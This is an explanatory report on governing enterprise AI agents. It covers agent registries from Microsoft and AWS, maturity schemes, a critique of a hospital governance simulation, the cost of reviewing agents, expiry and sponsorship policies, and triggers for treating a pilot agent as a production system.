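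Chambers and Hamill thought that software could find spreadsheets but could not tell which were critical. The same is true of agents, so a company needs both methods. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) suggests combining them, so that creating an agent triggers the questions about its owner, purpose and permissions. For agents that engineers build, Caylent's *Agent discovery at runtime with AWS Agent Registry* suggests that the deployment software could also write the register entry. Both ideas work only where the company controls the tools, so it would still need scans to find agents like the clerk's.

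Oswal and Cadeddu have written and tested a scanner to do this scanning, but their system does not run it yet. The system currently does a narrower kind of discovery. When an agent already under its control tries an action that nobody has defined, the system refuses the action and adds it to a list for an administrator to consider. The system is in a few private pilots, and the paper reports no measured outcomes.

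The paper reports that every controlled agent needs a helper program beside it to manage its credentials, which has been the biggest obstacle to adoption. If the control system fails, it refuses every request, so all the agents stop. One of its components, meant to verify records, verified none for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. Oswal and Cadeddu say simpler checks are enough for an agent that has a small, fixed set of actions and whose record no outsider will need to trust. The invoice agent probably fits that description.

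### A scheme with maturity levels

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes a broader scheme for hospitals. It combines a register with rules for settling conflicts between agents, limits on patient data, live policy enforcement, and automatic withdrawal of an agent's credentials when it is retired. Every active agent would need an expiry date.

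The scheme also uses seven measures to rate the hospital at one of four maturity levels. At level 2, at least 80% of agents have a named owner, no more than 10% are orphaned, and the hospital typically withdraws a retired agent's credentials within 14 days. At level 4, these thresholds are 99%, 2% and 48 hours. A hospital must meet all seven thresholds to move up a level, so excellent logs cannot make up for missing owners. Most of the thresholds come from the researchers' judgment or assumptions.

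Percentages like these can hide a problem with the most important agent. A hospital with 400 agents could meet the 95% ownership threshold for level 3 while 20 agents had no owner. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a Cloud Security Alliance framework that instead applies its four levels to individual agents, each of which earns more autonomy by proving trustworthy. That suits a pilot better, because somebody has to review the agent before it gets more autonomy.

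In simulations of three invented hospitals, Prakash and colleagues report that their scheme reduced incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance. The hospitals had 150, 400 and 800 beds and started with 4, 10 and 22 agents. The researchers ran 1,000 six-month simulations of each hospital under each of four approaches to governance.

In each simulated month, every agent could have seven kinds of mishap, such as losing its owner (a 5% chance) or drifting from its approved task (8%). The seven basic rates add up to 32%, so 100 agents would have about 32 mishaps a month. The researchers assumed that a hospital without governance would detect none of these, and that one with the full scheme would detect 78–92%, depending on the kind of mishap, once the scheme was working fully. The scheme's effectiveness rose from 50% in the first month to 97% in the sixth, an average of roughly 80%.

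The simulation's results largely follow from its inputs. Multiplying 78–92% by 80% gives 62–74%, which are the detection rates the paper reports as results. The fall in incidents is only slightly smaller, as expected if most undetected mishaps become incidents.

The paper calls the result robust because incidents still fell by 56% when mishaps were 50% more common and the number of agents grew twice as fast. But more mishaps affect the governed and ungoverned hospitals alike, so the percentage difference between them hardly changes. Weakening the scheme itself had a much larger effect. When its effectiveness stalled at about 74%, the medium-sized hospital had 0.186 incidents per agent per month instead of 0.111. The paper says stalling erased about 80% of the benefit, but its figures imply a loss of about 45%. A 60% reduction to 0.111 implies an ungoverned rate of about 0.28, and 0.186 is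 still a third below that.

Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that no data exist from real hospitals using the scheme. Their simulation cannot show whether a real register would detect most orphaned agents, or which parts of the scheme are worthwhile. They also conclude that a register alone is not enough. This is plausible, but they had assumed that a register would detect few mishaps other than duplicates and orphans. The simulation is more useful as a list of things a hospital could start counting.

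### What the platforms' registries record

Large technology companies now sell agent registries. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made its registry generally available in August (AWS, 2026). Microsoft has a registry in the software administrators use to manage Microsoft 365, and a separate system that gives agents their own identities.

| | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Agents added automatically | Microsoft's own, and those built in Copilot Studio | Those hosted on AWS's AgentCore service |
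| Owner | At least one "sponsor" for each agent identity; a technical owner is optional | No separate field, but a company can add the information |
| Expiry | Policies for inactive agents and periodic reconfirmation, in preview | No separate field |
| Effect of withdrawing an agent | Depends on the tool that somebody used to build it | Hides the agent from people searching the registry |

Automatic registration solves part of the problem that Oswal and Cadeddu describe, but an automatic entry can be nearly empty. AWS names each entry after an account number, a region and a resource code, and somebody has to add a description. The entry identifies an account but not a person. AWS removes it when the agent is deleted, so the registry, unlike the US government's inventory, keeps no history of retired agents.

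The security company Semperis tested Microsoft's registration process and found that the registry can also contain an entry with no identity attached. Microsoft (2026) said in May that its detection of agents on people's own computers would start with one program, OpenClaw, and add others later. The clerk's agent runs on another company's free online service, so neither registry would list it automatically.

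Removing an agent from a registry may not stop it. AWS's *Key capabilities* explains that administrators can "deprecate" an entry to hide the agent from searches, but this doesn't disconnect a payment report that already uses it. Pentyala's *Microsoft Agent 365* (2026) says that blocking an agent made with SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry affects only its availability in Copilot Chat. Administrators need to know this before they rely on blocking in an emergency.

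None of the fields these companies describe show who relies on an agent's output or what would stop without it. This is understandable, since AWS presents its registry mainly as a catalog for developers to find and reuse agents. A company that wants to know which agents are critical has to collect that information itself.

Some customers came to rely on AWS's registry while it was still a preview. AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide* gave preview users six weeks to move to the final version before the preview closed on September 17, 2026. It included separate instructions for customers who had already built production systems on the preview.

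No organization appears to have published results from an agent registry, such as the share of agents with an active owner before and after the registry was introduced. The companies' documentation describes features, so it is good evidence of what a customer can record but doesn't show how many agents stay under control.

### The cost of reviewing 400 agents

Suppose a company has 400 agents and reviews each one for 30 minutes every quarter. That takes 800 hours a year, or roughly half of one employee's time. If the company instead reviews 40 critical agents for two hours each every quarter and the other 360 for ten minutes each once a year, it needs 320 hours for the critical agents and 60 for the rest. The total of 380 hours is less than half as much, and each critical agent gets four times as much review time.

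The time saved depends on putting agents in the right group. Suppose 20 of the 360 agents reviewed once a year are actually critical. Each gets ten minutes of review a year instead of eight hours. If a fault begins at a random time, the next review is six months away on average, compared with about six and a half weeks under quarterly review, and a ten-minute review may not find the fault anyway. Moving all 20 into the critical group would raise the total review time to about 537 hours a year. The two-group system takes less time than reviewing everything quarterly until about 94 agents are critical.

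Rating an agent as critical gives its owner almost eight more hours of review a year, so owners have a reason to rate agents too low, as the bank's managers did when they listed their spreadsheets. The company could check the ratings by choosing 20 of the 360 agents at random and reviewing each for two hours, which would take 40 hours in total. If 20 of the 360 were in the wrong group, the sample would have about a 70% chance of including at least one. It would include only about one on average, but finding one would be enough to show that the ratings needed another look.

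Software can shorten these reviews by showing how often an agent ran, what it accessed and whether its owner still works at the company. Companies with many more agents will need this help, since reviewing 10,000 agents would take over 1,600 hours a year even at ten minutes each. In May, Microsoft (2026) told customers that owners' periodic reviews were still manual but that it planned to automate more of them.

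### Objections to registers and expiry dates

Requiring registration may drive people to build agents in secret. Surveys have found more misuse of AI at organizations that ban it, though the bans may not be the cause. If one employee registers an agent and then waits six weeks for a security review, others will not bother to register theirs. Employees would have more reason to register if it took two minutes and gave them a separate account for the agent and an alert when it stops. The company can save its slow reviews for agents that can make payments or read sensitive records. Some people will still hide their agents, so the company would also need to scan for them.

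Renewal can easily become a formality. An owner who gets an email with a "renew" button will usually press it, because renewing takes a second and stopping the agent might cause trouble. GSA staff never even completed the annual reviews of the agency's software bots. A better form would require the owner to name somebody who used the output in the past month and to compare a few results with the originals. The company should also count how many renewals led to a change. If owners renew all 400 agents without changing a permission or retiring anything, they are probably not reading the form. *Who Can Say No?* argues that the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is the best measure of control, and this is probably true of renewals too.

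Expiry could also stop a critical process. Microsoft's guidance warns that blocking or deleting agents that fail a review affects the people who depend on them. The danger is greatest for agents whose importance nobody has recorded, because the company would let those lapse.

Microsoft's preview policy for inactive agents notifies an agent's owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page on an independent site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Quarterly runs are usually 91 or 92 days apart, so the policy could disable a quarterly agent a day or two before its next run. The 30 days' warning helps only if the agent still has an owner. The orphaned invoice agent would never count as inactive, so an inactivity rule cannot replace an expiry date.

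A company can make expiry safer by warning the people who use the agent's output as well as its owner, and by choosing a date in a quiet week. If the owner of an agent already known to be critical misses a renewal, the agent should keep running and the owner's manager should be given a deadline for finding a new owner. But the expiry date has no effect if managers can extend that deadline indefinitely.

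Kurtz and Krawiecka describe another approach, in which an agent gets access for one task and loses it when the task ends. This limits what an attacker can do with a forgotten agent. But it does not make anyone ask whether the agent is still needed, because the invoice agent would request access again the next morning.

The last objection is that a named owner may be unable to do the job. The clerk could check due dates but not investigate a broken connection. Microsoft divides the role for this reason. *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes a sponsor, who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether it should continue, and an owner, who handles the technical side. Every agent identity must have a sponsor, but the owner is optional, so an agent can have nobody assigned to repair it.

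Sponsors can disable an agent but not re-enable it, according to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026). This limit is sensible because stopping an agent is usually safer than starting one, but an unsure sponsor may hesitate to stop an agent that only somebody else can restore. It would help if each new sponsor stopped the agent once, at an agreed time, with the person who can restart it on hand. *Who Can Say No?* similarly argues that a power to stop something is only a claim until somebody has used or tested it.

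Microsoft offers a way to transfer the sponsor role automatically when a sponsor leaves or changes jobs. This keeps the field in the register from going blank, but the new sponsor may never have heard of the agent. A transfer should count only when the new sponsor has accepted it and talked to the previous one. In the invoice example, that conversation would ideally have happened in October, before the clerk moved to sales and while the clerk still remembered that the due dates were rough.

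### When a pilot should change category

An annual review would have been too late for the invoice agent, which went from a test to a critical dependency in four months. A company could instead review an agent whenever its use changes. The triggers below are untested inferences from the invoice example and the cases of spreadsheets and other unofficial systems.

| Change | When it happened to the invoice agent | Suggested response |
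|---|---|---|
| The agent runs on a schedule or can write to shared data | March | Register it with an owner, a purpose and an expiry date |
| The planned end of the trial passes | April | Renew it for a stated reason, or stop it |
| A second person starts to use the output | May | Treat it as production: test it and name a substitute for the owner |
| Another system starts to read the output | July | Find out what would happen if it stopped or was wrong, and rate its importance |
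| The owner changes jobs | October | Have a new owner accept it, or plan its retirement |
| The agent gains the power to pay, delete or contact outsiders | Never | Review it before granting the power |

The agent met the first condition on its first day. If a schedule or write access were enough to make an agent a production system, a company would have to reclassify many trials immediately, and people would soon ignore the category. Either is a better reason to register an agent than to test it thoroughly. A second user is a stronger sign that a trial has become a production system, and Britain's FSA used the same sign for spreadsheets.

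Software can detect some of these changes automatically. The platform that runs an agent records its schedule and permissions, and the personnel system records when its owner changes jobs. The finance analyst's link would appear only in the table's access records, so a company that wants to notice new dependencies has to monitor access to the places where its agents store their results.

A trigger that is too sensitive would waste people's time, for example by firing when a colleague opens the table once out of curiosity. A company could set a threshold, such as use on three different days in a month, and test it on old records. It would count how many agents known to have become critical the rule would have flagged, and how many that did not.
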